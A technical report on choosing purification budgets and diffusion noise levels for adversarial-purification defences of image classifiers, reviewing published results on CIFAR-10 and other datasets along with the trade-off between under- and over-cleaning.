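# Choosing a Purification Budget at Test Time When the True Label and the Attack Size Are Unknown

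## What the defender knows and does not know at test time

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, by altering each input before classification to undo any change an attacker may have made. It is meant to counter adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The change to an image can be too faint to notice, so a person still sees a dog when the classifier returns "truck". In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found an effective way to compute such changes by following the gradient of an attack objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels helps the attacker most.

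Purification takes place at test time, after training, when inputs arrive without labels. The defender, meaning whoever runs the classifier, can place a purifier in front of an existing model without changing the model, but must then decide how much to alter each input. An attacker starts with the clean image, knows its correct label and chooses the size of the change, while the defender has only the image that arrives and cannot tell from it whether it was attacked.

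### Measuring a change to an image

Researchers test most of these methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. An image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1, and a change to it is a list of 3,072 differences. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences.

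The attack budget, written ε_adv, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 of the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, in this setting, more than in any other. Budgets in the other norms vary more. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses 0.5 in ℓ2, while *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

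These numbers are on different scales. If every one of the 3,072 values changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, and its ℓ1 length is about 96. So the ℓ∞ budget allows changes more than three times as long in ℓ2 as an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does. But the ℓ2 budget is looser for an attacker who changes only one colour value, because it allows that value to move by half its range, about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows.

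An ℓ1 budget allows even more kinds of change. Twelve units could turn twelve values from black to white, or shift all 3,072 by about one step each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, examined how much the spread of the change across values matters to the attacker. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed, capped the change to any single value, and ran three attacks on several standard classifiers. With caps of 32/255 or tighter, the attacks kept a median 97 per cent of their success. A defender who knew the budget would therefore still not know what the change looks like.

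The conversion matters when a defender measures purification in one norm and expects the attack in another. Hoang and colleagues let their purifier search within an ℓ2 distance of 2 to 3 from the input, and run most of their attacks at 8/255 in ℓ∞. An attack of that size can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so their smallest search radius exceeds the longest possible attack by only about 15 per cent.

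### The ideal problem and its two unknowns

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, set out what a purifier would do if it had all the information it needed. Let x be the clean image, y its true label, x_adv the attacked image and x_pfy the purified one. The obvious aim is to recover x, but different clean images can lead to the same attacked image, so x_adv alone does not determine the answer. Shi and colleagues therefore accept any nearby image that the classifier gets right:

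minimise L_cls(x_pfy, y)  subject to  ‖x_pfy − x_adv‖ ≤ ε_adv

Here L_cls is the classification loss, which is small when the classifier gives the true label a high probability. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved x by at most ε_adv, then x lies within ε_adv of x_adv, and the search region allowed by the constraint is certain to contain the clean image.

At test time the defender knows neither the true label y nor the attack size ε_adv. Requiring y would be circular, since a defender who had it would not need the classifier. The classifier's own prediction cannot replace y, because on a successfully attacked image that prediction is wrong, and minimising the classification loss L_cls at the wrong label would push the image deeper into the wrong class. Shi and colleagues instead minimise an auxiliary loss, L_aux, which can be computed from the image alone. In one version, the network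 predicts which of four angles the image has been rotated by. They assume that a change that disrupts the network's internal representation will hurt both this side task and the main one, so that lowering L_aux tends to lower L_cls too.

The gap left by ε_adv is of another kind. A benchmark budget is an agreement among researchers, and no real attacker has signed it. One might hope that the need to stay inconspicuous holds attackers to something like 8/255, but that depends on where the image appears. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, attacked product photos on shop pages with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, eight times the CIFAR-10 figure. Two human annotators still assigned the altered photos to the right class at least as accurately as the clean ones. The defender has to pick a limit of their own, the purification budget ε_pfy, and the problem becomes:

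minimise L_aux(x_pfy)  subject to  ‖x_pfy − x_adv‖ ≤ ε_pfy

Of the two replacements, the loss determines the direction in which to move x_adv, and the budget determines how far. A defender who knew ε_adv exactly would still not know the direction, because the region around x_adv contains images to which the classifier assigns different labels, including x_adv and x.

The two gaps also interact, which makes the budget hard to choose. Under the ideal objective, a generous limit could not harm the classification, since enlarging the search region can only lower the best attainable loss at the true label. But L_aux is a stand-in for that objective, and a larger region may well contain an image with a lower auxiliary loss and the wrong class.

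Shi and colleagues model their purifier on the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes small steps that raise the classification loss, and after each step it limits the total change to the attack budget. The purifier uses the same procedure to lower the auxiliary loss, limiting the total change to ε_pfy. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 20 steps of 2/255 and the purifier takes five steps of 4/255. They also use the auxiliary loss to choose ε_pfy for each image.

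### Three quantities called "size"

The phrase "the size of the attack" conflates three quantities that a defender has to distinguish: the attacker's permitted maximum, ε_adv; the length of the change actually present in this input, ‖x_adv − x‖; and the defence's own limit, ε_pfy. Hoang and colleagues give each its own symbol, which helps because the three can differ widely on one image.

The actual change to an input is zero if it was not attacked, and can be anything up to ε_adv if it was. PGD tends to use the full ε_adv, because its 20 steps of 2/255 could move a colour value by 40/255 if the change were not cut back to 8/255. Other attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, look for a small change that is enough to fool the classifier. When Shi and colleagues ran these two, they cut back only the results that exceeded the bound and left the rest at the size the attack had reached.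 Shirian and colleagues warn that ℓ1 attacks may also use substantially less than the nominal budget.

Suppose three images arrive at a classifier whose designers assumed ε_adv = 8/255. One is unaltered, one has been changed by 3/255, and one by the full 8/255. Setting ε_pfy to 8/255 puts the clean version of each within reach, but each needs a different correction. The unaltered image needs none, so any change to it is at best unnecessary. A purifier of this type doesn't automatically leave it alone, though. Each step in the scheme of Shi and colleagues depends only on the sign of the gradient, so it moves a colour value by the full step length, however small the gradient, up to the limit set by ε_pfy. A budget chosen for the worst permitted attack therefore also applies to unaltered images, which may be nearly all the inputs in ordinary use.

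### Diffusion purifiers and the noise level

Many recent purifiers contain no explicit ε_pfy. They rely on a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from images and can, starting from pure noise, generate new ones. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defence that they call DiffPure. It begins by mixing noise into the input:

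x(t*) = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · noise

The weight α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise level t* rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier receives the result. The method works because an adversarial change is a faint, precisely arranged pattern that stronger random noise drowns out. The model then fills the detail back in based on what ordinary images look like. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as the noise increases.

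Some papers give t* as a number of steps and others as a fraction of the whole noising process. *MANI-Pure* takes 100 steps out of 1,000, which matches the t* = 0.1 that Nie and colleagues use against the 8/255 attack. With the noise schedule given in *MANI-Pure*, α is then about 0.90. The image keeps about 95 per cent of its amplitude and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models usually use. That is about five times the largest change the attacker may make to a colour value, since 8/255 becomes 0.063 on this scale.

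The noise level acts as a budget because it governs how much of the input survives. At t* = 0 the purifier hands back exactly what it received. As t* rises, less of the output comes from the input and more from the model, so the level has to be high enough to drown the attack and low enough to keep what identifies the class. Nie and colleagues put a bound on the result. With high probability,

‖x_pfy − x‖ ≤ ‖x_adv − x‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · A + γ · B

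where γ is zero at t* = 0 and grows with t*, and A and B do not depend on t*. The first term on the right is the actual change to the input, not the attacker's permitted maximum. The other two are the price of purifying.

However, the bound is a very loose limit. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone exceeds 26 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the largest change allowed by the 8/255 budget has a length of about 3.5 on that scale. So t* is a budget in a weaker sense than ε_pfy. It controls how strongly the purifier changes the image but does not cap the change to any one colour value. Because the noise is random, the same image can also come out differently on two runs.

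### Scoring a defence, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier labels correctly with the defence running, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked inputs. The most robust model that Bunzel lists in the 8/255 setting reaches 93.6 per cent clean and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy. Its robustness comes from training on adversarial examples, not from purification. Lin and colleagues also report how much clean accuracy a model loses when the defence is switched on.

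Robust accuracy is the harder figure to trust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack which misses the most damaging change gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is, so what the attacker knows matters a great deal.

In this report, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, and computes the attack as if no defence existed. Lin and colleagues and *VideoPure* (2025) use the term in this sense. An adaptive attacker knows both the classifier and the purifier and designs the attack against the two together. NIST uses gray-box more broadly, for any level of knowledge between almost none and full, and counts adaptive attacks as white-box. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a gray-box attacker knows the defence and can run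 it, but cannot compute gradients through it.

Adaptive attackers need extra tools because a purifier may contain steps with no usable gradient and may behave randomly. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier in the forward pass but uses an approximate gradient in the backward pass, often that of the identity function. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over several runs, so that the attack works against the defence's typical behaviour rather than a single random run. PGD+EOT is PGD with gradients averaged this way. AutoAttack, another standard test, combines four attacks, including Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

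Even with these tools, an evaluator can make a mistake without noticing. An appendix to *CLIPure* (2025) describes how a default software setting made the defence look stronger than it was. The purifier uses gradient steps, so the attacker has to differentiate through them, but the setting silently omitted this differentiation.

The best purification budget can depend on the kind of attack, which the defender also does not know when the image arrives. On CIFAR-10, the defence of Hoang and colleagues with a purification radius of 2 has 91.18 per cent accuracy on clean images and 87.88 per cent under a gray-box PGD attack, but only 48.17 per cent under an adaptive attack that uses BPDA. Increasing the radius to 3 lowers clean accuracy to 85.68 per cent and gray-box accuracy to 84.17 per cent, but raises accuracy under the adaptive attack by about 21 points, to 69.08 per cent. Some of that gain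 may come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues trained partly on images purified at radius 3.

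## Under-cleaning and over-cleaning

Under-cleaning is an error that remains because the purifier changed the input too little to neutralise the attack. Over-cleaning is an error that the purifier causes or leaves in place by changing the input so much that the output loses information about its class. An attacked image can suffer either error, but an unattacked image can suffer only over-cleaning because it contains no attack to neutralise.

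Some errors come from neither under-cleaning nor over-cleaning. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests purification on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Without purification, its classifier labels 95.11 per cent of unattacked signs correctly, and the other 4.89 per cent are the classifier's own errors. A researcher who has the labels can sort the remaining errors by running the purifier again at another budget. If more cleaning yields the right label, the error was under-cleaning, and if less cleaning does, it was over-cleaning. For some attacked images no budget works, because every setting strong enough to remove the attack also removes the features that identify the class. A defender at test time doesn't have the true labels, so they cannot run this check or tell from a wrong label whether to raise or lower the budget.

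### How far the output can land from the clean image

Write d for ‖x_adv − x‖, the length of the change actually present in the input. The purifier may move the input by at most ε_pfy, so the triangle inequality gives

d − ε_pfy ≤ ‖x_pfy − x‖ ≤ d + ε_pfy

The left side is the part of the attack that must remain even if the purifier works perfectly. It reaches zero when ε_pfy equals d, so the purifier can recover the clean image only if its budget is at least the size of the actual change. The right side is the worst possible outcome, and it grows as the budget increases.

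Take a single pixel value of 100 that an attacker has raised by 8, to 108.

| Purification budget | Possible outputs | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 to 112 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 100 to 116 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 92 to 124 | 0 | 24 |

If an attack moves a pixel by 8 from its true value of 100, a purification budget of 4 leaves an error of at least 4. A budget of 8 is enough to restore the pixel to 100, so raising it to 16 only increases the possible error, which can then reach 24, three times the attacker's change. If the pixel was never attacked, the largest possible error equals the budget.

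In a whole image the direction of the move matters as well as its length. Suppose the purifier moves the image a distance r, measured in ℓ2, at an angle θ to the straight line back to the clean image. Then

‖x_pfy − x‖² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

and the move brings the image closer only if cos θ exceeds r/(2d). A move as long as the attack has to point within 60 degrees of the right direction. A move more than twice as long as the attack leaves the image further from the clean one than it was on arrival, whatever its direction. With 3,072 colour values, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle from the way back, so a purifier that moved at random would nearly always make matters worse.

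The classifier may still label a purified image correctly even if it differs from the clean image. Let m be the distance from the clean image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. The output is certain to be right if d + ε_pfy < m. A successful attack produces a misclassified image, so d is at least m and no budget meets this condition. For an unattacked image the condition is ε_pfy < m, which rarely holds either. On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier of Nan and colleagues fell from 96.68 per cent accuracy to zero under an 8/255 attack. Every test image it had labelled correctly therefore had a misclassified image within 8/255, and a purifier with that budget could in principle produce it. This is uncommon in practice because a purifier does not search for the classifier's mistakes as an attacker does, so these distances describe only the worst case.

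### Purifiers seldom restore the original

The case for a budget of at least d assumes that the purifier will use its reach to go back to the clean image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found little sign that purifiers do this. They examined simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. For each one they purified an image, then added random noise of plus or minus 16/255 to every colour value, purified the noisy version, and compared the two outputs. They did this with five different noise patterns and sorted the colour values into three groups:

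- "purified" values, which never differed from the first output by more than 2/255;
- "smooth" values, which differed by more than that every time and always in the same direction, although the noise had pushed them both up and down;
- "sensitive" values, where the output still depended on the noise.

Many values fell in the smooth group and fewer in the purified group. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent shift. They base this on maps of the three groups and did not measure how far the outputs were from the clean image. The finding is suggestive, but it may not fully apply to attacks because the maps were made with random noise.

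If it is right, the condition ε_pfy ≥ d is not sufficient, because a purifier that can reach the original may still produce a different image. The condition is also not necessary. In the pixel example, suppose the classifier returns to the right label once the value drops to 105. A budget of 3 is then enough, although 100 remains out of reach. Such cases should be common under PGD, which tends to use its whole allowance and often pushes an image well past the point where the label changes. The upper limit of d + ε_pfy still holds, since it doesn't depend on which image within its budget the purifier produces.

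The same experiments measure over-cleaning directly, by counting new mistakes on unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly without a purifier. A mean filter, which replaces each value with the average of a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, caused mistakes on 13.0 per cent of these images, and DiffPure on 4.8 per cent. A gray-box PGD attack at 4/255 also succeeded more often against the mean filter, on 31.4 per cent of images compared with 6.0 per cent for DiffPure. Raising a purifier's budget may reduce under-cleaning and increase over-cleaning, but a poor purifier can produce more of both than a better one.

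### What noise does to the attack and to the class

In a diffusion purifier the noise level t* takes the place of ε_pfy. Nie and colleagues showed for continuous noise that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw together as t* rises. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, proved the same for models that add noise in discrete steps. They measure the gap between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the two are identical. If q and q′ are the distributions of clean and attacked images after t steps, then

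D(q_t ‖ q′_t) = D(q_{t+1} ‖ q′_{t+1}) + D(q(x_t | x_{t+1}) ‖ q′(x_t | x_{t+1}))

The identity holds because the next noising step is the same for both kinds of image and so adds nothing to the gap. The last term cannot be negative, so the gap after t + 1 steps is never larger than the gap after t.

The proof holds for any two starting distributions, including photographs of dogs and photographs of trucks, so the noise that merges attacked images with clean ones also merges the classes with each other. Diffusion purification relies on the attack being smaller than the differences between classes and fading first. The theorem does not give a noise level at which the attack has faded but the class has not, and for some images there may be no such level.

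Noise also hides less of an attack than a comparison of single pixels suggests. At t* = 0.1, the noise on any one colour value is much larger than an 8/255 attack. But the attack is a pattern across 3,072 values, and its total length can be about ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the direction of that pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could still detect it in the noised image. The denoiser isn't given the pattern, which is why the method can work at all. But the attack is still in the image, so under-cleaning remains possible even when the noise is much larger than the attack at every pixel.

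To bound the damage on the other side, Zollicoffer and colleagues treat purification as the recovery of a message from a noisy channel. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is α/(1 − α), where α is the weight on the input in the mixing formula. No denoiser, however good, can push the average squared error below a floor called the minimum mean-square error, or MMSE. Their second and third theorems place the average distance between the purified and the clean image between two limits:

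MMSE(t*) − d ≤ average of ‖x_pfy − x‖ ≤ MMSE(t*) + δ(t*) + d

Here δ is the extra error of the trained model compared with the best possible one. As t* rises, the signal weakens and the MMSE grows. For a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the MMSE equals 1 − α, so it is about 0.1 at t* = 0.1 and reaches 0.5 when signal and noise are equally strong. When the input is unattacked, d is zero, and the lower limit is then error that even a perfect denoiser introduces. In an example from Zollicoffer and colleagues, purification from step 200 recovers the original picture closely, while purification from step 500 produces a visibly different one. Their proof treats an average distance as an average squared distance, so the theorems are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

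They use this analysis to argue for many short rounds of noising and denoising instead of one long one. In the Gaussian case, with the usual noise schedule, one round of 100 steps has an MMSE of about 0.10, while ten rounds of 10 steps have a total of about 0.02. But the attack term d is the same in both bounds, so the argument applies only to over-cleaning. It doesn't establish whether ten short rounds neutralise an attack as well as one long round.

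In their gray-box tests on CIFAR-10, five rounds at step 39 gave 90.41 per cent clean accuracy and 88.39 per cent robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. Against an attack four times as large, at 32/255, twelve rounds at step 49 gave 89.20 and 69.87 per cent. The stronger setting lowered clean accuracy by only about a point, so over-cleaning of ordinary images can hardly explain the fall of more than 18 points in robust accuracy. Most of that fall is probably due to under-cleaning, though the larger attack may also hide some of the detail that identifies the class.

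### Two points on a line

A small example quantifies over-cleaning. Suppose the clean data consist of two points, −1 and +1, one for each class. An input at +1 receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the denoiser returns it to the nearer point. The denoiser chooses the wrong point if the noise moves the input below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives this probability and two variations.

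| σ | Input at +1, nearest point | Input at +1, random draw | Attacked input at 0.8, nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 22.5% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 39.8% | 34.5% |

All the figures approach 50 per cent as the noise grows, at which point the output says nothing about the input.

Many diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, add fresh randomness while denoising, so they do not simply return the nearest clean point. The "random draw" column is for an ideal purifier of this type, which picks each clean point with the probability that the noised value came from it. This purifier errs more often than the nearest-point rule. Its error rate is exactly half the MMSE for this example. The MMSE formula that Zollicoffer and colleagues give is the one for an input of plus or minus 1.

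In the last column, an attacker has moved the input from +1 to 0.8 before the noise is added. The input is still well on the correct side, but the error rises by three to five percentage points. The noise does not cancel the shift, so the shift biases where the denoiser ends up.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents the same picture, with clusters of data around −1 and +1. It calls it a purification error when a sample starts in one cluster and ends in the other. The paper's formal condition is that the predicted class differs from the true one. That would also cover under-cleaning, but the mechanism the paper describes is over-cleaning. It also stresses that Nie and colleagues' convergence theorem does not guarantee that the restored image belongs to the original class.

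Their own defence uses far more noise than DiffPure but preserves the class because the purifier keeps a copy of the received image and, during denoising, pulls the sample back towards a point near that copy. On CIFAR-10, they varied the standard deviation of the noise, σ, from 0.5 to 32. Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT rose up to σ = 16 and then fell, while clean accuracy hardly changed. In the two-point example, σ = 16 would mean a wrong restoration 47.5 per cent of the time, so most of what the output retains of the input must come from the pull towards the copy.

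Choosing the strength therefore now means choosing when to stop the pull, rather than the amount of noise. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull run to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the output reproduced the attack along with the image. Stopping earlier, while more noise remained, raised robust accuracy at first but lowered clean accuracy. To keep clean accuracy above 90 per cent, they recommend stopping at a noise level of 0.585 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.434 for ℓ2 attacks. These levels are close to the smallest σ in the table, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the noise that remains when the pull ends. Nguyen and colleagues describe the trade-off as a ring around the received image. The output should lie further than κ_min from the image, to avoid rebuilding the attack, and closer than κ_max, to avoid losing the class. As with stopping earlier, widening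 the ring helps only up to a point.

### When the class depends on faint detail

For two images a distance D apart, the chance of a wrong restoration is Φ(−D/(2σ)), since only the noise along the line between them matters. The same noise level therefore causes many more errors where the classes are close together than where they are far apart, which is one reason the best t* differs between images.

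*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests three detectors that decide whether a picture is a real photograph or a generated one, a task where the classes are very close. Each detector reconstructs the picture with all or part of a generative model and looks at the small reconstruction errors, which differ between real and generated pictures. An 8/255 attack reduced the detectors' accuracy to nearly zero.

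Jiang and colleagues then purified the attacked pictures with diffusion models at a range of noise levels. In most settings accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the same as guessing on an even mix of real and generated pictures. Purifying unattacked pictures also cut accuracy, to 62.8, 51.1 and 53.8 per cent for the three detectors. A purifier makes a picture more like those its model has learned to produce, which removes the slight irregularities that the detectors use.

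Over-cleaning may not fully explain the attacked pictures. Jiang and colleagues point out that the attacker computed the perturbation through the detector's reconstruction step, which resembles purification, so some of the attack may well survive the purifier. In that case the defence removes the evidence but leaves part of the attack in place, and no choice of t* would fix that.

### Step counts as budgets

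Some purifiers have neither a limit on the total change nor a noise level that sets their strength. They improve the image step by step, so the number of steps serves as the budget. One example is the purifier of Nan and colleagues, which handles attacks that blur or distort an image or cover part of it, as well as ordinary added perturbations. It starts from the received image and searches jointly for a clean image and a description of the attack. The loss penalises an unlikely clean image, a large perturbation, and a mismatch between the received image and the two estimates combined.

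Nan and colleagues varied the number of steps on 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs with a 7 by 7 pixel adversarial patch in the middle.

| Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63.48% |
| 200 | 72.26% |
| 500 | 74.22% |
| 1,000 | 60.74% |

Nan and colleagues tested on 512 images, so the gain between 200 and 500 steps is ten images and could be chance. The fall between 500 and 1,000 steps is 69 images and is much less likely to be chance. At 1,000 steps the defence does worse than at 100. They think the likely cause is that the search over-optimises its description of the perturbation, which would let the description include parts of the sign itself. That would be over-cleaning, but they don't report clean accuracy for the longer runs, which would have helped to confirm it.

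The weights in the loss also act as budgets. One test used an attack that distorts the image by shifting its pixels, and held the weight on the mismatch at 5. Accuracy was 44 per cent with no penalty on the size of the estimated perturbation, rose to 57 per cent at a penalty weight of 0.01, and fell to 6 per cent at a weight of 1. The purifier introduced new distortions if the penalty was too small, while too large a penalty made it leave the attacker's distortion in place.

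The right number of steps also depends on the kind of attack. For CIFAR-10, Nan and colleagues list 20 steps against ordinary added perturbations and 500 against blur, distortion or patches. A defender who does not know the kind of attack cannot safely default to the larger number, given what happened to the traffic signs at 1,000 steps.

More purification steps do not always do more damage. *CLIPure* works on CLIP, a model that represents images and short texts as vectors and labels an image by finding the class description whose vector points in the most similar direction. The simpler of its two versions leaves the pixels unchanged and turns the image's vector towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a". Each step is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two vectors, so the steps shrink towards zero as the vectors align. The search on traffic signs has no fixed target,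 and its estimate of the perturbation can keep absorbing more of the image.

The geometry also explains why the extra steps may do little harm before that point. Every step adds some of the same phrase vector to the image's vector. If the phrase is about equally similar to all the class descriptions, this raises all their scores by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. An equal increase cannot correct a wrong label either, so any repair has to come from small differences in how well the phrase matches each class. *CLIPure* reports high robust accuracy, but this is weak evidence of such repair because the attack used to measure it was faulty. Despite the levelling off, enough steps would align every image's vector fully with the phrase vector, and every image would then receive the same label.

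## Fixed budgets set by an assumed attack and validation data

The simplest way to set a purification budget is to choose one number before deployment and apply it to every input. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) recommends a value that overestimates the attack budget but still keeps accuracy high on clean images.

Their purifier relies on PixelCNN, a neural network that reads an image row by row. For each colour value it gives the probability of every whole number from 0 to 255, in view of the values before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image, and the purifier looks for the most probable image within its budget:

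maximise p(x_pfy)  subject to  ‖x_pfy − x_adv‖∞ ≤ ε_pfy

An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser mostly made the images less probable. Song and colleagues therefore go through the image once and replace each colour value with the most probable one within ε_pfy of the value received. With a budget of 255/255, the received values would have no influence and every input would become the same picture.

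On CIFAR-10 they set the budget to 16/255 and ran attacks of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. On Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they used a budget of 32/255 against attacks of 8/255 and 25/255.

### What the overestimate assumes

The rule works if the defender knows a plausible upper limit on the attack size, if purifying more than necessary reduces accuracy only slightly, and if the defender can measure that reduction on labelled clean images.

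The CIFAR-10 results allow a check on the first assumption, because the budget of 16/255 is at least as large as every attack tested. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on the purified images. The FGSM attack takes a single full-length step along the sign of the gradient.

| Attack budget | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73% | 71% | 80% | 78% |
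| 8/255 | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| 16/255 | 24% | 25% | 80% | 78% |

Song and colleagues kept one budget throughout to show that their defence is insensitive to attack size. The last two columns give this claim only weak apparent support, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner seldom need the whole allowance, so a higher limit hardly changes these attacks. Against FGSM and PGD, accuracy falls by more than 45 points. Even a budget twice the size of the attack leaves accuracy at 46 per cent. At an attack size of 16/255, the clean image lies at the edge of the search region, so the purifier would have to move most colour values the full distance in the right direction to recover it.

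These attackers did not know about the purifier. Against a later adaptive attack at 8/255, the defence kept only 9 per cent accuracy.

The upper limit is a guess. The altered product photos that Lin and colleagues tested at 64/255 still looked right to human annotators. A purifier with a budget of 16/255 could not reduce the largest changes below 48/255.

Purification lowered clean accuracy from 92 to 85 per cent for one classifier and from 89 to 82 per cent for another. Song and colleagues call the decline slight, although it nearly doubles the first classifier's error rate on clean images, from 8 to 15 per cent. The figures are a little rough, since one of the three clean accuracies they list for this classifier is 88 per cent, even though the clean images and the budget should be the same for all three.

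The third assumption is only partly right, because clean images can reveal too much purification but not too little. Clean accuracy usually falls as the budget grows, so a defender who maximised it alone would not purify at all. The lower limit on the budget therefore has to come from the assumed attack. The upper limit depends on how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to give up, and Song and colleagues do not say how much that should be.

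A similar rule works better for repairing models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) recommends the strongest cleaning that preserves performance on clean data, and its method requires no example of the attack. One setting, an angle threshold, could vary from 30 to 70 degrees while the attack's success rate stayed at zero and a caption-quality score changed by less than 2 points. With such a plateau, it is safe to overestimate how much cleaning is needed. Purifiers that alter inputs seldom have one, because their accuracy on clean data tends to fall even with light purification. Even for backdoors, the paper advises lowering the threshold if the defender suspects that the attacker has adapted to the defence.

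### DiffPure's noise level

Nie and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, describe DiffPure as independent of the kind of attack. That is true of the diffusion model, which they did not train on attacked images. The noise level t* is another matter. Within each experiment it is the same for all inputs, but it changes from one experiment to the next:

| Images | Attack in the test | t* |
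|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2, or a spatial distortion | 0.125 |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.15 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 16/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.4 or 0.5 |

The first two rows use the same images and classifiers and differ only in the attack, which a defender does not know at test time. The third row is closer to real use because one noise level must work against three attacks. At that level, the defence reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on clean images, about 70 per cent against each of the two norm-bounded attacks, and 55.0 per cent against the distortion.

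Nie and colleagues also varied t* on CIFAR-10. As t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They used the same attacks as in their main results and describe no separate validation images. They measured robust accuracy on 512 test images. Their text gives the best levels as 0.075 for the ℓ∞ attack and 0.1 for the ℓ2 attack, the reverse of the levels in their main experiments. The two numbers were probably swapped, because they also write that the ℓ2 attack disturbs images the least, which would call for the lower level.

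Later work made one of these choices a convention. Unless it states otherwise, *MANI-Pure* uses t* = 0.1, or 100 steps, for both norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although Nie and colleagues had used three different levels for these cases. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that 100 steps leave part of the attack in some images.

The best noise level also changes when the attack is stronger. To attack DiffPure, Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a shortened denoising process that they could differentiate directly. Under PGD+EOT at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38 to 46.84 per cent. When they varied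 the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, robust accuracy peaked near 200, twice the usual setting.

The best noise level also depends on the classifier. Lee and Kim placed the purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier that already had 69.03 per cent robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 58.24 per cent with 100 noising steps and to 52.97 per cent with 200, so the best of the three noise levels for this classifier was zero. Nie and colleagues had found that combining a purifier with this kind of classifier improves robustness, but they had measured it with AutoAttack and the adjoint method.

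Overestimating t* also slows classification. On Nie and colleagues' hardware, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds at t* = 0.05 and nearly 11 seconds at t* = 0.1, compared with a twentieth of a second without purification.

### How knowledge of the attack enters validation

Lee and Kim write that proper validation of these settings is impossible in general, because diffusion models train without adversarial examples. To validate anything beyond clean accuracy, the defender must simulate an attack, and the chosen budget then suits that attack. They chose their own budget, for example, by searching many settings for the highest robust accuracy. The result was eight rounds of purification, four with 30 noising steps, two with 50 and two with 125. The last two rounds use 200 steps for ImageNet and 80 for a house-number dataset. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy to 55.82 per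 cent from DiffPure's 46.84, at about the same clean accuracy. But they describe no separate images for the search, and the final test again uses PGD+EOT.

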